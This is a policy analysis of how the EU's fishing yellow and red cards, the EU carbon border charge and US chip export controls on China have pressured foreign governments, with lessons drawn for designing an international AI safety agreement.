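The European Union has got several countries to rewrite their fishing laws by threatening to stop buying their fish. It acts under its own law, not a treaty like the Montreal Protocol, so the exporting countries had no vote on the rules. Exporters take the threat seriously because the EU is the world's largest importer of fish, with 34 percent of world trade by value, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU action to combat illegal fishing* (2022). But some countries have stayed under a ban for years, and the EU has never imposed one on a major power.

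### Certificates, warnings and bans

The law, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1005/2008* (2008), took effect in January 2010 and targets illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing, such as fishing without a license or misreporting the catch. Almost all wild-caught sea fish entering the EU must come with a catch certificate, in which the country where the boat is registered (the flag state) confirms that the boat caught the fish legally.

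European officials can't watch every boat, so they depend heavily on the flag state's government. In 2019 they received about 285,000 certificates and turned away only 29 imports, or about one for every 10,000 certificates. If a flag state signs whatever its boats submit, the certificates are of very little use. Fining individual boats is a poor alternative. *Casting light on the workings of illegal fishing markets* (Le Billon, Ladefoged and Sumaila, 2026) cites a 2006 estimate that even if authorities caught one offender in five, fines would have to rise 24-fold to make illegal fishing unprofitable. The regulation therefore puts pressure on governments as well as boats.

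The European Commission, the EU's executive, starts with informal talks. It sends the government a questionnaire, usually has experts examine a sample of its certificates, and may visit if the government agrees. It can also offer training and advice. If the talks fail, the Commission issues a public warning, called a yellow card, with its reasons and an action plan. The first deadline is six months, but the Commission can extend it. A yellow card doesn't stop trade, though some EU countries, such as Denmark, check fish from warned countries more closely.

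If the government still does too little, the Commission gives it a red card, and EU countries must refuse all fish caught by its boats. The Council, where the governments of EU countries vote, then decides whether to put the country on a formal list, which adds other penalties, such as a ban on selling the country fishing boats. The Council lists and removes countries by qualified majority, so no single government can veto either decision. To get off the list, a country must show that it has fixed the problem, and the Council also considers whether the improvement will last.

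The Commission asks whether a country has met its existing duties under international law to prevent illegal fishing. It considers whether penalties are heavy enough to take away offenders' profits and which fishing treaties the country has joined, and it makes allowances for developing countries with few officials. But the Commission can give a country credit for applying a regional fishing organization's rules without being a member, much as the ozone treaty let outsiders that complied keep trading. This helps with Taiwan, which most treaties exclude. The Commission lifted Taiwan's yellow card in June 2019 after what EU Reporter's *EU lifts Taiwan's yellow card following reforms* (2019) describes as a major upgrade of its fisheries laws and administration.

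### How many countries changed

The auditors found that the Commission had warned 27 countries by 2022. Two more bans followed in 2023, on Cameroon and on Trinidad and Tobago, and the Commission warned Senegal in 2024, according to Nông nghiệp và Môi trường's *EC has issued a 'yellow card' to Senegal* (2024).

| Step | Countries | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow card issued | At least 28 by June 2024 | |
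| Yellow card lifted | 14 by 2022 | One to four years after the warning |
| Red card issued | 8 by the end of 2023 | Two years after the warning for the Comoros, more than seven for Trinidad and Tobago |
| Ban lifted | 3 | 13, 20 and 35 months |
| Ban still in force | 5 in early 2025 | Since 2014 for Cambodia |

*Illegal, unreported and unregulated (IUU) fishing* (Popescu and Chahri, 2017) gives the times for the three lifted bans. *European Union #228 (v.7)* (2025), a notice the EU filed with the World Trade Organization, lists the five countries still under a ban: Cambodia, Cameroon, the Comoros, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Trinidad and Tobago.

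These figures leave out the countries that changed their rules before the Commission warned them. The EU IUU Fishing Coalition's *Third-country carding process* (2016) reports that the EU had approached almost 50 countries by then, and that most made important reforms without a warning. The coalition is a group of campaigners who support the scheme, but the auditors also found that most countries reform before a warning. Some of them were probably willing to improve anyway and needed only advice.

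### Thailand

Thailand has a large fishing fleet, is a major center for tuna processing and sells a lot of fish to the EU. In 2011 the Commission found that Thailand's fishing laws and controls were inadequate, and that it did a poor job of checking its certificates and the documents its factories issue for processed fish. Four years of informal cooperation produced little progress.

The Commission gave Thailand a yellow card in April 2015. Thailand then adopted new fisheries laws, introduced criminal penalties for the worst offenses and set up a new system for tracing fish through its ports and factories. The Commission lifted the card in January 2019 (EUbusiness, *EU lifts Thailand's 'yellow card' for illegal fishing*, 2019).

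This is fairly good evidence that the threat mattered, because the Commission had asked for reforms for four years and got them only after the public warning. But a military government had taken power in 2014 and could change laws without an elected parliament, so the warning may not fully explain the reforms.

Thailand stood to lose less than its total fish exports. A red card bans fish caught by the country's own boats, so Thai factories could still have exported tuna to the EU if other countries' boats had caught it. They might have lost some of this business if European supermarkets had become wary of all Thai fish.

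Thailand also became the first country in Asia to ratify the Work in Fishing Convention, an international agreement on conditions for fishing crews, according to VASEP's *EU lifts 'yellow card' on Thailand*. The fishing regulation does not list this convention among the treaties the Commission should consider, but the Commission was holding separate talks with Thailand about labor and welcomed the ratification. An exporter might take this as a warning that a powerful buyer can add to its demands.

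After lifting the card, the Commission set up a joint working group with Thailand to continue their talks. *Elucidating the Paradox of Regulating Environmental Sustainability (Mis)management and Motivations*, an interview study of Thai fisheries, found that more than half of interviewees expected the new rules to help marine life recover. One employer said that migrant workers now had to sign one-year contracts, which made them easier to control. These are opinions from a small group rather than measurements of fish stocks, and the contracts may not benefit the workers.

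Reforms can fade once the threat of a ban has gone. The Commission lifted its warnings to Panama and Ghana, then found that both had reduced their efforts against illegal fishing, and gave each a second warning.

### Vietnam and the countries under a ban

Vietnam, another large exporter to the EU, has been under a yellow card since October 2017. The Commission inspected for the fifth time in March 2026. In August the Vietnamese government approved a plan to get the card lifted by the end of the year, which requires complete and accurate information on every registered fishing boat (Huyền Vy, *Vietnam targets removal of EU 'yellow card' on IUU fishing in 2026*, 2026). In October a deputy prime minister called getting the card lifted "a particularly important political task" (Tuoi Tre News, *Vietnam targets EC's IUU fishing 'yellow card' removal as top political priority*, 2026). In December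 the fisheries ministry was still urging coastal provinces to fix the problems (Báo Ảnh Việt Nam, *Key Tasks to Fully Address IUU Fishing Violations*, 2026).

The warning has kept the attention of senior politicians for nine years, but Vietnam still doesn't meet the Commission's standard. Controlling a large number of boats is hard, and Vietnam may have needed more time. But repeated extensions also give a government less reason to hurry, because they make a ban seem less likely. Suppose reforms would cost a country 10 a year, and a ban would cost it 40 before it could get the ban lifted. If it sees a 20 percent chance of a ban in the next year, the expected loss from waiting is 8, so it waits. If it sees a 30 percent chance, the expected loss is 12, so it reforms.

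Trinidad and Tobago also had much longer than six months. The Commission warned it in April 2016 and banned its fish only in September 2023, according to World Fishing's *Trinidad and Tobago red-carded for illegal fish failings*. A stricter timetable would make the threat more believable, but it would also punish governments making real but slow progress.

Other countries can put up with a ban because they sell the EU little or no fish. This was true of 14 of the 27 countries the Commission had warned by 2022. The Commission says it warns them because many rent out their flags, registering foreign boats for a fee without supervising them. The Comoros, a group of islands off East Africa, let agents around the world register boats under its flag. Its government did not know where the boats were or what they caught outside its waters. The country got a yellow card in 2015 and a red card in 2017,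 and was still under the ban in early 2025.

Boat owners can also escape the ban easily by registering their boats in another country, and can then keep selling to the EU. Foreign boats can still fish in a banned country's waters and export the catch. The EU has since closed part of this loophole. The current regulation forbids Europeans to own or run boats under a banned country's flag and gives them two months to ask for the boats' removal from that country's register (European Union, 2024). This takes business away from the country that rents out its flag, but owners can still move their boats to another country's register.

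### Effects on illegal fishing

The effect on fishing is much less clear than the effect on laws. The EU IUU Fishing Coalition (2022) reports that the scheme has reduced illegal fishing. Le Billon and colleagues note that the world's unreported catch has fallen since the mid-1990s and that trade measures such as the EU's may be part of the reason, but the fall began about 15 years before the regulation took effect. They add that boats may be passing off more of their illegal catch as legal.

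Estimates of the worldwide illegal trade in fish show no large drop. The estimated range was 7.7 to 14 million metric tons a year for 2005 to 2014, and 8.4 to 15.4 million for 2015 to 2019. These ranges are so wide that the trade could have really fallen without the estimates showing it, and a worldwide total can't show what changed in Thailand.

Some of the fish that the EU refuses is probably sold elsewhere. Other buyers account for two-thirds of world trade by value, and the next two largest importers still had large markets for fish without an acceptable certificate. According to the auditors, the United States required importers to trace 13 types of seafood, which made up nearly half of its imports, and Japan did not yet have a national scheme in 2022.

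### Are large trading partners spared?

Le Billon and his colleagues point out that measures like the EU's mostly target developing countries. They worry that this could hurt small-scale fishers while helping large companies and long-distance fleets, which are better at getting around the controls.

China is the most obvious omission from the 27 countries that the Commission had warned by 2022. It accounted for 38 percent of the world's long-distance fishing between 2015 and 2017, and a third of the 972 boats that one monitoring group listed for illegal fishing between 2010 and 2022 flew its flag. These figures don't prove that Chinese boats break the rules more often than others, because such a large fleet would have many boats on the list anyway. But a scheme that leaves out China misses a large part of illegal fishing.

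The Commission has warned some important partners: Thailand, Vietnam and Ecuador, which all sell a lot of fish to the EU, and Taiwan, whose long-distance fleet is second only to China's. But by early 2025 it had not banned fish from any of the four. Thailand and Taiwan avoided a ban by reforming, so Vietnam is the better test of whether the EU would ban a major supplier. So far the Commission has preferred more inspections to a ban there.

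### What a warning system for AI would need

The EU's experience suggests that one large buyer can get smaller exporters to change their laws without negotiating a treaty. A group of states with a large market for AI services could similarly admit a foreign service only if its home government certified that the developer had tested it properly, and warn governments that certified carelessly. A public warning, which Nordhaus's all-or-nothing tariff does not include, does not reduce the members' trade, and the action plan sets out exactly how the other government can avoid a ban.

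Members of an AI agreement would first need to agree on a standard. A catch certificate only confirms that a boat obeyed the rules where it fished, so fish from waters with no catch limits still counts as legal. An AI certificate from a country with weak safety laws would have the same flaw. Members would also need to work much faster than the Commission, because a developer could release several new models in the one to four years that countries have taken to get a yellow card lifted. They would also have to stop developers from moving to another country on paper, as boats do when they change flags.

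The strict limits an AI agreement might place on advanced AI would also require governments to give up far more than the Commission asked of fishing countries. The Commission mostly asked those countries to carry out duties they already had under international law, and their own fishers gain if fish stocks recover.

A major power could also retaliate, or keep developing AI for its own market. The EU can easily do without fish from the Comoros, but its companies would struggle to replace American AI models and cloud services. If the EU gave the United States a yellow card over AI safety, American officials could reasonably expect that a red card would never follow.

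## What carbon border charges have changed abroad

The EU's carbon border charge makes importers pay for the greenhouse gases that foreign factories released in making goods such as steel. It applies to China, India and the United States as well as to small exporters, whereas the EU has never banned fish from a major power. The charge has probably led some governments to price their own industries' emissions sooner. But the pressure is modest, and many of the new carbon prices still cost companies very little.

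### How the charge works

Factories in the EU need a permit, called an allowance, for every ton of carbon dioxide they emit. This gives a steelmaker a reason to move to a country where emissions are free and ship the steel back to Europe, a problem known as carbon leakage. For years the EU dealt with this by giving heavy industry free allowances. It created the border charge, officially the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, to replace them, as Neder (2026) explains in *A guide to the EU CBAM*. The charge's main aim is therefore to protect European producers that pay for their emissions, which gives the EU a reason to keep it even if no foreign government responds.

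The charge covers iron and steel, aluminum, cement, fertilizer, hydrogen and electricity, according to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026). From October 2023 to December 2025, importers only had to report the emissions from making these goods. At first, 8 percent of their entries used actual figures from the producer, and most of the rest used standard estimates. By mid-2025 that 8 percent had risen to 53 percent, according to the European Commission's report *On the application of the Regulation on the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2025). Many foreign producers therefore began measuring their emissions before any payment was due.

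Since January 2026, importers have owed one certificate for each ton of emissions, at a price that follows the price of EU allowances. Those that bring in no more than 50 tons of the goods a year are exempt. That exempts about 90 percent of importers, but the charge still covers 99 percent of the emissions. The charge will rise gradually until 2034 as European factories lose their free allowances. Certificates don't go on sale until February 2027, so importers have not yet paid for 2026, and everything foreign governments have done so far has been in response to an expected charge.

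On December 1, 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to add 417 products to the EU's carbon border charge from 2028, most of them industrial goods made largely of steel and aluminum. This would raise the value of the imports covered from €111 billion to €265 billion a year, according to EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026). Both sides still have to adopt the deal formally.

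### Credit for a carbon price paid abroad

An importer can deduct a carbon price that the producer has paid in its own country. Suppose an importer buys 1,000 tons of steel, and making each ton released 2 tons of carbon dioxide. If certificates cost €80 each, the importer owes 2,000 of them, or €160,000, once the charge is fully phased in. If the steelmaker has paid €20 per ton of carbon dioxide at home, or €40,000 in total, the importer can deduct 500 certificates and buy the remaining 1,500 for €120,000.

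| Carbon price at home | Paid at home | Paid to the EU | Total | Total if there were no deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €160,000 | €160,000 | €160,000 |
| €20 a ton | €40,000 | €120,000 | €160,000 | €200,000 |
| €80 a ton | €160,000 | €0 | €160,000 | €320,000 |

The deduction keeps exporters from paying twice if their government taxes carbon. Without it, the border charge would discourage such a tax. The total due on this shipment is €160,000 whatever the government does, but the government decides how much of that money stays in the country.

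The Commission published the detailed rules in November 2026. *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026) reports that they recognize carbon pricing systems in China, India, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom and several other countries. A carbon price counts only if it is compulsory and applies to goods sold at home as well as exports, so a government can't qualify by taxing only the steel that goes to Europe.

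This makes the credit more expensive to get. Fischer and Mehling note in *Recognizing Third-Country Carbon Prices Under the European CBAM* (2026) that exports to the EU commonly make up only 1 to 6 percent of a foreign country's output of the goods. If the steelmakers in the example produce 20,000 tons and send 1,000 to Europe, a carbon price of €20 on all of it costs them €800,000. Without that carbon price, they would have paid €40,000 of this to the EU. The other €760,000 is an added cost that they pay to their own government, so the finance ministry may like the carbon price much more than the steel industry does.

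A government might try to spare its industry by giving out free allowances, as the EU did, but importers can't deduct a carbon price from the border charge if nobody paid it. Fischer and Mehling suggest a way around this. A country could set a high carbon price for everyone, give free allowances to factories that sell at home and make exporters pay in full. The exporters' payments would be credited against the border charge, and the country would keep the money. Factories that sell at home would still gain by cutting emissions, because they could sell spare allowances, but on average they would pay much less than their European competitors.

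### New carbon prices since 2019

Fischer and Mehling count 57 carbon taxes and emissions markets outside the EU in August 2025, up from 32 in 2019, when the EU announced its carbon border charge. They report that several major emitters named the charge as a main reason for acting. By May 2026, India, Japan, Mauritania, Serbia and Vietnam had introduced new systems, and Brazil and Turkey were developing theirs, according to Zawya's *Global carbon emissions pricing raised record 107bln in 2025* (2026).

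The best statistical evidence comes from *Carbon pricing beyond borders* (2026), a study by the Brussels think tank Bruegel. It covers 163 countries from 2014 to 2025 and compares them by exposure, meaning how much of their trade the charge affects. After 2019, more exposed countries became more likely to announce carbon pricing. One percentage point more exposure raised the probability of adopting it by about 2 percent. The effect came mostly from high-income and upper-middle-income countries. Poorer countries barely responded, and Bruegel's *The European Union is exporting carbon pricing through trade* (2026) suggests that they lack the officials and money to run such a system.

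If the charge caused part of this spread, its influence abroad could matter far more than its direct effect. The imports it covers account for at most 0.6 percent of world emissions. Fischer and Mehling cite an estimate that new systems in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Turkey and Vietnam, together with the extension of China's market to industry, could put a price on another 12.5 percent. If the charge caused only a tenth of that, it would extend carbon pricing to twice as many emissions as it covers directly. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour found that border taxes achieve very little, but they did not include a deduction for foreign carbon prices in their model, so they could not detect this effect.

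### How much would have happened anyway

Carbon pricing was already spreading before the EU announced its charge. The world had only 5 carbon pricing systems in 2005, according to Outlook Business' *Carbon Pricing Now Covers Two-Thirds of Global GDP*. The number outside the EU therefore grew by about two a year until 2019, and by about four a year from 2019 to 2025. Growth might have sped up without the charge, since nearly every country had promised to limit its emissions under the Paris Agreement of 2015.

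Some of the governments that acted also had other reasons. Serbia wants to join the EU and would eventually have to adopt its climate laws. The EU has committed €197 million to Serbian energy projects since 2019, and it paid for a legal review of Vietnam's emissions market. China was planning a national carbon market before 2019, although the market's later extension to heavy industry fits the timing of the charge better. The Bruegel study compares countries before and after the announcement, which can account for lasting differences between them. It is less able to separate the charge's effect from other changes after 2019 in the countries that trade most with Europe, such as new EU aid.

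In 2024 Mehling, in *Climate Change and Trade Policy*, called the evidence for the charge's influence "circumstantial", but it has since grown stronger. The European Commission goes further and calls the charge "a catalyst for carbon pricing", though it is judging its own policy.

Counting new systems also exaggerates the change, because a system can exist without costing companies much. Fischer and Mehling write that carbon prices in emerging economies are typically well below the EU's, and that free allowances can bring the average cost per ton close to zero. The credit gives governments a reason to charge more for emissions from goods sold to Europe, since the EU collects whatever they don't. But they lose nothing to the EU by exempting factories that sell only at home. Whether they will charge exporters more should become clearer after importers start buying certificates in 2027.

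Some exporters have responded without waiting for their governments. The Commission cites a study by Vriz and colleagues of Indian steel companies in the period before anyone owed the charge. Companies with emissions near or below the European average kept their export volumes stable and raised their prices by 2 to 3 percent. High-emission companies' prices fell by around 9 percent. This rewards cleaner production, but a country's lowest-emission steelmakers can do well in Europe even if its government takes no action.

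### Objections and concessions

China and other emerging economies call the EU's charge a "unilateral trade measure" and got it onto the agenda of the UN climate talks in November 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Europe wanted its carbon border tax to go global*. Developing countries complain that it makes no exception for them. Mehling reports that the EU's trading partners have threatened legal action, and by 2024 India was preparing for a dispute. Russia filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization in 2025.

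The critics have a reasonable point about leakage. Mehling notes that there is still little evidence of climate policies driving factories abroad, so a foreign government may well suspect that the EU mainly wants to protect its own industry. The EU can answer that free allowances for its factories limited leakage, and that leakage could get worse as it withdraws them.

Governments that publicly oppose the charge are still preparing to comply with it. One analyst quoted by Daily Sabah said Beijing was keeping up diplomatic pressure while making sure it was ready for the charge. Doing both makes sense for a government that wants the charge abolished but doesn't expect that to happen. Complaining takes little effort, and a carbon market at home limits the loss if the charge stays.

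The EU has softened the charge in several ways. It exempted small importers, delayed the sale of certificates and lowered the share of the expected bill that importers must cover during the year, from 80 to 50 percent. The December 2026 deal adds a conditional "emergency brake" for when prices spike (Silva 2026, *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension*). These changes help importers whichever country their goods come from, but the Commission also promised the United States "additional flexibilities" in a joint trade statement in August 2025. If the Commission exempted American producers, it would find it much harder to tell India and China that the charge treats everyone alike.

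Fischer and Mehling would make an exception for the poorest countries instead. When certificates cost €80, for example, importers of these countries' goods might pay only €20 per ton of emissions. The 44 countries that the United Nations classes as least developed produced about 1 percent of the world's carbon dioxide in 2019, so the EU would lose little by charging less for their goods. The lower charge would also answer the complaint that the policy moves money from poor countries to rich ones.

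Other governments are copying the charge. Iceland and Norway, which already belong to the EU's carbon market, will apply it from January 2027. Britain will introduce its own that month, with much lower costs for importers, according to *UK unveils indicative CBAM calculation values for 2027* (Silva, 2026). Australia, Brazil, Canada and Taiwan are considering similar measures. As more markets adopt such charges, exporters will have fewer places to sell high-emission steel without paying one, much as the ozone treaty left outsiders with fewer places to sell CFCs.

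### The Climate Club has no penalty

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, set up a Climate Club in 2022 and opened it to other countries the next year. Unlike the club Nordhaus proposed, it has no minimum carbon price for members and no tariff on outsiders. The Commission describes it as a forum for dialogue. In 2025 the club issued voluntary principles on carbon leakage and a pledge to expand the market for low-emission steel and cement.

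By December 2025 the Climate Club had 45 members, 16 of them EU countries. It could attract them without penalizing non-members because it requires very little of them. The club may still help governments agree on how to measure emissions from steelmaking, which would make border charges easier to run.

The Bruegel researchers call the EU's charge a "unilateral version" of a climate club, because it gives trading partners a reason to adopt similar policies. A foreign government can get the full credit without signing anything or accepting European leadership, which probably makes it easier to comply while still objecting in public. But that government has no vote on the rules.

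### A weaker push than a flat tariff

The EU can defend its charge on the grounds that importers pay roughly the same per ton of emissions as European factories. Nordhaus's tariff would be harder to defend, because it would also hit a shirt maker with almost no emissions to put pressure on the shirt maker's government. The EU also gives a country with a carbon price of €20 a €20 credit, while Nordhaus's all-or-nothing tariff would give it none.

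The pressure is weaker for the same reasons. Dolphin and Ferrucci (2026), in *The EU's CBAM*, estimate that the charge costs no country more than 1.2 percent of the value of its exports to the EU. A country that sells the EU €10 billion of goods a year would lose at most €120 million, while a 4 percent tariff on everything would cost it €400 million if trade stayed the same. They add that the cost is much higher for some products, such as steel and aluminum, and would grow if the EU covered more industries or its carbon price rose sharply.

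Exporters can also avoid some of the charge by sending their cleanest steel to Europe and selling the rest elsewhere. The EU makes each plant average its emissions across the different ways it makes the same product, but a company with two plants can still supply Europe from the cleaner one. In the joining rule from the first section, the full loss L is small for most countries, and the share they can avoid, s, may be quite large.

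China shows the limits of this kind of pressure. In a model by Beaufils, Wanner and Wenz, China would join a group of countries with the EU's carbon price only if that price were below $20 a ton, according to the University of Würzburg. China does have its own carbon market, and the EU gives credit for it, but China needs to charge only some carbon price to get that credit. A penalty that allows partial compliance can lead many governments to adopt a policy that falls far short of the standard the penalty's designers want.

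Members of an AI agreement could copy the credit by accepting safety tests that a foreign government already requires and asking its developers only for the missing ones. They could also begin with a reporting phase, in which foreign developers disclose their tests before they face any penalty. But a company that pays a charge can keep selling its product. This is acceptable for steel, since cuts elsewhere can make up for the emissions, but not for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Members would still need to ban the most dangerous models.

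## Will members keep up chip restrictions that cost their own firms?

The United States has refused to sell China its best AI chips since 2022, but it has twice licensed weaker chips it had previously withheld. This matters for any AI agreement that relies on denying chips, because denial, unlike a tariff, costs members' own companies revenue every year.

US chip restrictions on China are the closest thing to a test of whether governments will accept losses to their own firms. The test is imperfect because China has no agreement to join, so Washington has been trying to slow it down rather than recruit it. A government that was trying to recruit might keep its restrictions for longer or drop them sooner.

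### Why each seller is tempted

Suppose two members make competing chips, and an outsider's orders are worth 10 in profit. If both members refuse to sell, each gains safety worth 8. If either sells, the outsider gets the chips and neither member gains any safety. If both sell, they split the profit.

| | The other member refuses | The other member sells |
|---|---|---|
| **Refuse to sell** | 8 | 0 |
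| **Sell** | 10 | 5 |

Each member earns more by selling chips, whatever the other does. Both therefore sell and get 5 each, even though they would have got 8 each if both had refused.

A seller with no competitor, such as ASML in extreme ultraviolet machines, doesn't risk losing sales to a rival in another member state. Members are more tempted to loosen restrictions on high-bandwidth memory, which three companies in two countries make, and on the many kinds of chip-making equipment that American and Japanese companies both sell.

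### American restrictions since 2022

| Date | What Washington did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| August to October 2022 | Required licenses for Nvidia's A100 and H100, then restricted advanced chips and chip-making equipment more broadly | Nvidia sold China modified versions, the A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | Required licenses for those too | Nvidia designed the H20 for China |
| April 2025 | Required a license for the H20 | Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge |
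| July and August 2025 | Reversed course and licensed some H20 sales | Nvidia sold about $60 million worth |
| January and February 2026 | Began licensing the more powerful H200 | Nvidia sold few until August, then $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in a quarter |
| November 2026 | Restricted overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies | Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China |

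The modified chips show how a company can keep selling under a technical limit. The 2022 rule covered chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections. The 2023 rule dropped the connection test and limited processing power instead. Nvidia then built the H20, which has much less processing power but very fast memory, which makes it good at running trained models. The 2025 rule covered memory speed as well. The US government took about a year to close the first gap and 18 months to close the second. Members of an AI agreement would need to revise their limits faster, or chipmakers would always be able to sell chips nearly as good as the restricted ones.

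The H20 restriction was sudden and expensive. Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter before the rule arrived and could not ship another $2.5 billion. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (now titled *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*) dates the reversal to three months later. According to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), officials said they expected the government to receive at least 15 percent of the revenue from licensed sales, but the government never published a rule requiring it.

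Trump agreed to H200 sales to China after meeting Xi in 2025 and after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and the license requires Nvidia to bring them to the United States for inspection. They then incur a 25 percent import tariff, which would be roughly $600 million on $2.4 billion of sales. The tariff may not hurt China much, because Nvidia warns that it might be unable to pass the cost on to its customers.

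In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* said Kessler has pressed staff to approve sales faster.

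By then Beijing was the bigger obstacle. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing admitted the first chips case by case in August and required companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. In November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for China's permission to enter, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason for halting shipments. Because China was already turning most of the chips away, the halt is weak evidence about American resolve.

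Washington has been fairly consistent about the very best chips. It refused to license the H100 when that was Nvidia's top product, and it now refuses to license Blackwell, the generation after the H200. But it has been willing to bargain over second-best chips, which keep improving. A state outside the agreement would therefore probably expect to lose access to the newest chips for as long as it stayed out, but to get the previous generation eventually.

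### The bills before Congress

Congress is trying to make the restrictions harder to reverse. In July 2026 lawmakers moved three export control measures into the annual defense bill, which Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, calls a new escalation in the two countries' technology rivalry:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months.
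- The MATCH Act aims to bring allied countries' restrictions on chip-making equipment into line with American ones.
- The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way of confirming where they are.

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). He was the last lawmaker who had to approve adding them to the defense bill, and Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress still has to vote on the final text, and Trump has to sign it. In October 2025 the Senate passed another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, as part of that year's defense bill, but negotiators later dropped it.

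The administration already refuses to sell China Blackwell chips, so the OVERWATCH Act would change little at first. It would mainly stop Trump from trading them away at the next summit, and it would not affect the H200 program.

### What China is worth to Nvidia

Nvidia reports its sales to customers headquartered in China, including Hong Kong, in *Segment Information*, part of its annual accounts. The shares below are calculated from those figures.

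| Year ending in January | Sales to Chinese customers | Total sales | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
| 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |

Sales to Chinese customers doubled in the year after the October 2023 rule, which suggests that the restrictions limited Nvidia's growth more than they reduced its existing business. Sales fell only after the H20 restriction. These figures cover gaming and networking products as well as AI chips, and a Chinese company may have its chips delivered to another country. This is probably why Nvidia still reported $19.7 billion in sales to Chinese customers for a year that ended with the company describing itself as "effectively foreclosed" from China's market for data center chips.

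### When other customers will take the chips

Supporters of chip denial can reply that it costs firms very little while chips are scarce, and Nvidia's recent results support them. Nvidia forecast revenue of $108 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, assuming no sales of data center processors to China. It reported $115.8 billion, about double the figure a year earlier. Licensed sales to China made up 2 percent of this, so Nvidia would have beaten its forecast without them. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that the company expects about $130 billion in the following quarter, not counting any licensed H200 sales.

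However, Nvidia lobbied even when its chips were scarce. In November 2025, while Huang was pressing for H200 sales, Nvidia (2025) announced that its cloud chips were "sold out". A company that has already sold out is mostly thinking about later years. Nvidia argues in its annual report that its exclusion from China has helped competitors build a base of customers and software developers, which they can use to challenge it everywhere. The worry is reasonable, even though Nvidia wants the restrictions loosened and companies list every risk they can think of in annual reports.

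Other customers may also not want the chips that a company made for the outsider. This explains much of the H20 charge, which covered unsold stock and orders Nvidia could not cancel. A ban that everyone expects to last costs a company less than one that comes and goes, because the company never makes those chips.

Finally, the shortage may end. Nvidia commits to buying some components more than a year ahead, so a slump in demand could leave it with chips that only the outsider would buy. The investment bank Jefferies estimates that the November rule on overseas data centers could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). That is 10 to 14 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue at the latest quarterly rate. Kress answered that the backlog of orders for newer chips would protect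 overall revenue. If the backlog runs out, members will have to decide, for the first time since the AI boom began, whether to keep restrictions that substantially reduce their own firms' sales.

### A seller's loss and the members' gain

Nvidia's figures give a rough estimate of the sales that members would lose. Suppose that refusing to sell to China costs an American chipmaker $20 billion in orders a year, close to Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers in its 2026 financial year. Nvidia's gross margin that year was 71 percent, according to its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*. At that margin, the refused orders would have brought in $14.2 billion of gross profit. The loss would be smaller if other customers bought the chips.

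Suppose also that China's membership would be worth $100 billion to all the members together, including $20 billion to the United States. (Both figures are invented.) The table shows how much a year of denying China chips must raise the chance of it joining to be worth the cost, leaving out retaliation and any benefit from slowing China down.

| Share of chips that others buy | Seller's yearly loss | Increase needed, for all members together | Increase needed, for the United States alone |
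|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $1.4 billion | 1 percentage point | 7 points |
| 50% | $7.1 billion | 7 points | 36 points |
| None | $14.2 billion | 14 points | 71 points |

During a shortage, even a fairly ineffective penalty could be worth keeping, because firms can sell the withheld chips to other buyers. If half the chips have no other buyer, a penalty that raises the chance of a state joining by 10 percentage points is still worthwhile for the members as a group, but not for the United States, which bears the whole loss and gets a fifth of the benefit.

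### Allied firms

Some allied companies depend on China more than Nvidia does. Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest maker of chip-making equipment, earned around 40 percent of its revenue in China in the year to March 2025. China's share of ASML's sales rose from about 14 percent in 2022 to 36 percent in 2024, partly because Chinese chipmakers hurried to buy machines while they still could. If members announce a restriction long before it takes effect, their companies can therefore become more dependent on the non-member for a while, and the non-member can build up a stockpile.

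The Dutch and Japanese governments adopted some of the restrictions Washington wanted. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an extreme ultraviolet machine to a Chinese customer. It did not renew the license after American pressure, which Reuters reported in January 2020, and ASML never shipped the machine. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra 2025) credits the first Trump administration with pressing for the ban on these machines and the Biden administration with coordinating wider equipment controls among allies. Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, was arguing for stricter controls. After the American rules of October 2022, Japan took nine months to restrict 23 kinds of equipment, and the Netherlands took almost eleven to require licenses for the more advanced of ASML's older, deep ultraviolet machines. Both countries still let their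 companies sell China much less advanced equipment in large quantities, and American officials have complained for years that the companies also maintain machines already installed there.

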